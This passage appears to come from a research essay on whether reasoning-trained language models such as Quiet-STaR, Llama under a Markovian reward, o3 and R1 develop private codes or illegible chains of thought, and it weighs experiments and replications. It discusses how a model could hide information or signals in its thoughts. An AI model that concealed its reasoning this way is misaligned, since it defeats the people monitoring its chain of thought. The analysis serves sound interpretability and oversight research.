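Even a short thought could hold such a code. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to about 15 bits and a 12-token thought up to about 180. But Quiet-STaR samples its thoughts at random during training, which corrupts messages. If the model gives the intended token a probability of 0.9 at each step, it writes a 2-token message correctly 81% of the time and a 12-token message only 28% of the time. Repeating the important tokens would protect the message, but a short thought has little room for that.

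Limited training is probably a greater obstacle to a private code. A run has roughly 205,000 positions with one thought at each, so a phrase that appears in one of every 10,000 thoughts would turn up only about 20 times. Only a few of those might come before the name of a French river, which gives the model little chance to learn the phrase as a signal for one. It would have thousands of chances to learn a signal for something common, such as a number or the end of a sentence. If Quiet-STaR's model developed a code, it was more likely a handful of crude signals than a language.

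Researchers could look for such signals by counting how often a string recurs across thoughts and what kind of text follows it. The magnesium thought begins with "1 --,", and Zelikman and colleagues don't report whether other thoughts do too. If the string recurs mainly before one kind of text, it would be a candidate for the insertion test. If it almost never recurs, it is probably a sampling accident. Recurrence alone would prove little, since reinforcement can also preserve useless strings.

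A similar argument has arisen over o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on the post *the unintelligibility is ours* doubts that o3 learned this style because it was more efficient than English, and asks why an efficient language would repeat a word several times in a row. The commenter suggests that o3's language drifted because nothing rewarded it for staying close to human writing.

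Repetition is evidence against compression, because a shortened argument should have no unnecessary words. It is weaker evidence against a code, since a repeated token could represent a number or guard against sampling errors. Deleting one repeat of "disclaim" and checking whether the model's next steps change would be more informative than judging the phrase by its appearance.

### A model that sees only its thought

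Viteri and colleagues provide the best evidence that a likelihood reward can produce thoughts that other models can interpret. They first posted their paper in 2024 and have since revised it substantially; it now cites work from 2026. They call a model Markovian if it predicts from its thought alone.

In their Wikipedia experiment, the model reads 200 tokens of an article and writes a thought of up to 50 tokens. It must then predict the next 100 tokens. The thought is too short to hold either the article so far or the text to be predicted, so the model has to select. The reward is

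r = ln p(y | t) − ln p₀(y | t₀),

where y is the true text, t is the trained model's thought, and p₀ and t₀ are the probability and thought from a frozen copy of the original model. The program scores several thoughts for the same passage and compares them with each other. As in Quiet-STaR, a further term trains the model to predict better after its thoughts.

One printed example is about apoptosis, the programmed death of cells. After a stray opening phrase, the thought restates the article's first sentence in 16 words instead of 22, leaving out details such as "single-celled" and the example of yeast. This is compression that any reader can follow, but the prompt included an instruction to compress the model's understanding of the text. The frozen copy had the same instruction but wrote general remarks about the article's style and difficult vocabulary, so training made the thought more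 informative.

The thought is also a summary and contains no reasoning about what comes next in the article. Quiet-STaR's model doesn't need a summary, because the document is still in its context.

Viteri and colleagues also applied the method to questions, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the Markovian model lost than the comparison model when the researchers damaged the thoughts.

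| Task | Before training | Sees only the thought | Also sees the question | Extra loss from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | 5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 25.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 4.4 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic stories) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 11.2 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | −1.5 |

On average, models given only the thought scored 66.6%, compared with 70.2% for those also given the question. So most of the information needed to answer can fit in a thought of 50 to 150 tokens.

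The addition task shows that a model can depend on the text of its thoughts even when it can see the question. Replacing 20% of the characters in the thoughts roughly halved the number of correct answers in both models. Each line of the calculation uses the total from the line before, so one wrong digit makes the later totals wrong too.

The researchers tested each kind and degree of damage to the thoughts on 1,024 held-out Wikipedia examples. The figures below show how much more log-probability the Markovian model lost than the comparison model.

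| Share of the thought damaged | Characters replaced | Tokens deleted | Cut from the end | Cut from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| 60% | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Replacing a fifth of the characters misspells most words, since a five-letter word stays intact only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Cutting the first fifth of the thought produced no difference between the models. This fits the apoptosis example, whose opening phrase carries almost no information.

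These results don't distinguish compressed reasoning from a private code, because random letters would ruin both an English summary and a coded one. Testing a reworded summary of the same article would have been more informative, because it would have changed the tokens but kept the meaning.

In the transfer test, which bears more directly on the question, Viteri and colleagues gave Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 the thoughts that Llama had written about GSM8K problems at successive stages of training. As Llama's own predictions improved, so did those of the other three models. In a second test, Mistral's thoughts about Wikipedia articles improved Llama's predictions in the same way. Viteri and colleagues emphasize the result with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model that they consider unable to decode sophisticated hidden messages. They conclude that the thoughts express reasoning in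 natural language.

The GPT-2 evidence supports the claim that the thoughts have ordinary meaning better than the claim that they contain reasoning. In a published GSM8K example about the weights of two frogs, the thought ends with the answer, that the larger frog weighs 108 pounds more. GPT-2 could predict this number by copying it from the thought without following any of the steps. A nonsense thought such as "blorp zan 108" might help GPT-2 almost as much. Deleting the answer from each thought before giving it to GPT-2 would show whether the steps also help.

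The Wikipedia test avoids this problem, because a 50-token thought can't contain the 100-token target. But the second model isn't given the article, so even the word "apoptosis" would help it a lot. A list of keywords would probably pass the test, and it would still count as compression, since the keywords have their usual meaning.

Viteri and colleagues present the transfer results as curves that rise together, without a table of how much each model gained. The curves rule out a private code that explains all of the improvement, but the size of the gains matters because such a code could still explain a small part of it. Suppose training increased the benefit of Llama's thoughts by 1.0 for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral. Most of the improvement would then come from content that both models can use, but the remaining 0.3 could come from a private convention or from Llama's greater skill at using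 its own style.

The training also discouraged codes in a way that Quiet-STaR's didn't. Viteri and colleagues used a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, for diverging from the frozen model. If the trained model always writes a token to which the frozen model gives a probability of 0.001, the penalty for that token is 0.1 × ln(1/0.001) = 0.69. For a token with a probability of 0.5, it is 0.07, a tenth as much. The researchers acknowledge that a model could in principle hide the answer or the question in its thought, and they credit this penalty and the tendencies of gradient descent with preventing it. They don't report a transfer test without the penalty, so nobody knows how much it contributed. They also leave human evaluation of the thoughts to future work.

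### Illegible reasoning in R1

Reports on models rewarded for correct final answers are more alarming. Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested R1 on 100 difficult science questions from GPQA, with the answer options removed, and sampled three responses to each. GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was.

*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated this experiment and found far more legible reasoning when a different company ran the model. It also compared the answers. It counts a score of 7 or more as highly illegible.

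| | Original run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Highly illegible responses | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The 20.3% comes from a recount of Jose's shared data. The paper reports 29.4%, but the recount did not yield that figure from any of the shared runs.

The strange text appeared where the model was doing badly. In the original run, 42 of the 60 highly illegible responses ended in a wrong answer. On questions where the average score had been 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the repeat, when the model wrote normally.

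This pattern is hard to reconcile with a learned code. A code learned in training would be stored in the model's parameters, so it should appear wherever a company runs those parameters correctly. The repeat study instead attributes the unreadable text to a faulty setup, which can make R1 produce strings that look almost like random draws from its vocabulary. These strings can also appear in the final response, where a private code for reasoning would have no purpose.

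Jose found the replication convincing and conceded that some of the paper's claims lack good evidence. He added that GPT-4o may have scored some legible but hard-to-follow reasoning too high. He still found it interesting that other results in the paper suggest models get some use out of illegible reasoning. He pointed out that strange text could help a model more than no text, even if clear text would help it more still. In one of his tests, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, legibility barely correlated with correctness overall. On many individual questions, though, the two were correlated, positively for some questions and negatively for others.

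To find out whether the illegible text itself helps, researchers have to remove it and see how the answers change. The repeat experiment didn't try this, though its author suspects that stopping R1 when the text became illegible would do little harm to its answers. Jose's paper did test removal, but as in Baherwani and colleagues' deletion test, a fall in accuracy might show only that the model needed something in that position, not that it was reading a code.

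Even without the faulty setup, Jose's results would apply only partly to Quiet-STaR. R1 was trained with rewards for correct answers to whole problems, and it can reason at length before it responds. Quiet-STaR's thoughts are a few words long and are rewarded for helping to predict the next few tokens of a document. R1 has more room for a code, and a code could increase its reward more, so finding one in R1 would not imply that Quiet-STaR has one.

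The lesson about setups applies more easily to Quiet-STaR, because the released model needs special code to generate its thoughts. Someone could repeat wassname's inspection using greedy decoding and blocking the start and end markers. If most of the garbling disappeared while the predictions stayed as good, the garbled words would be neither compressed reasoning nor a code that the model needed.
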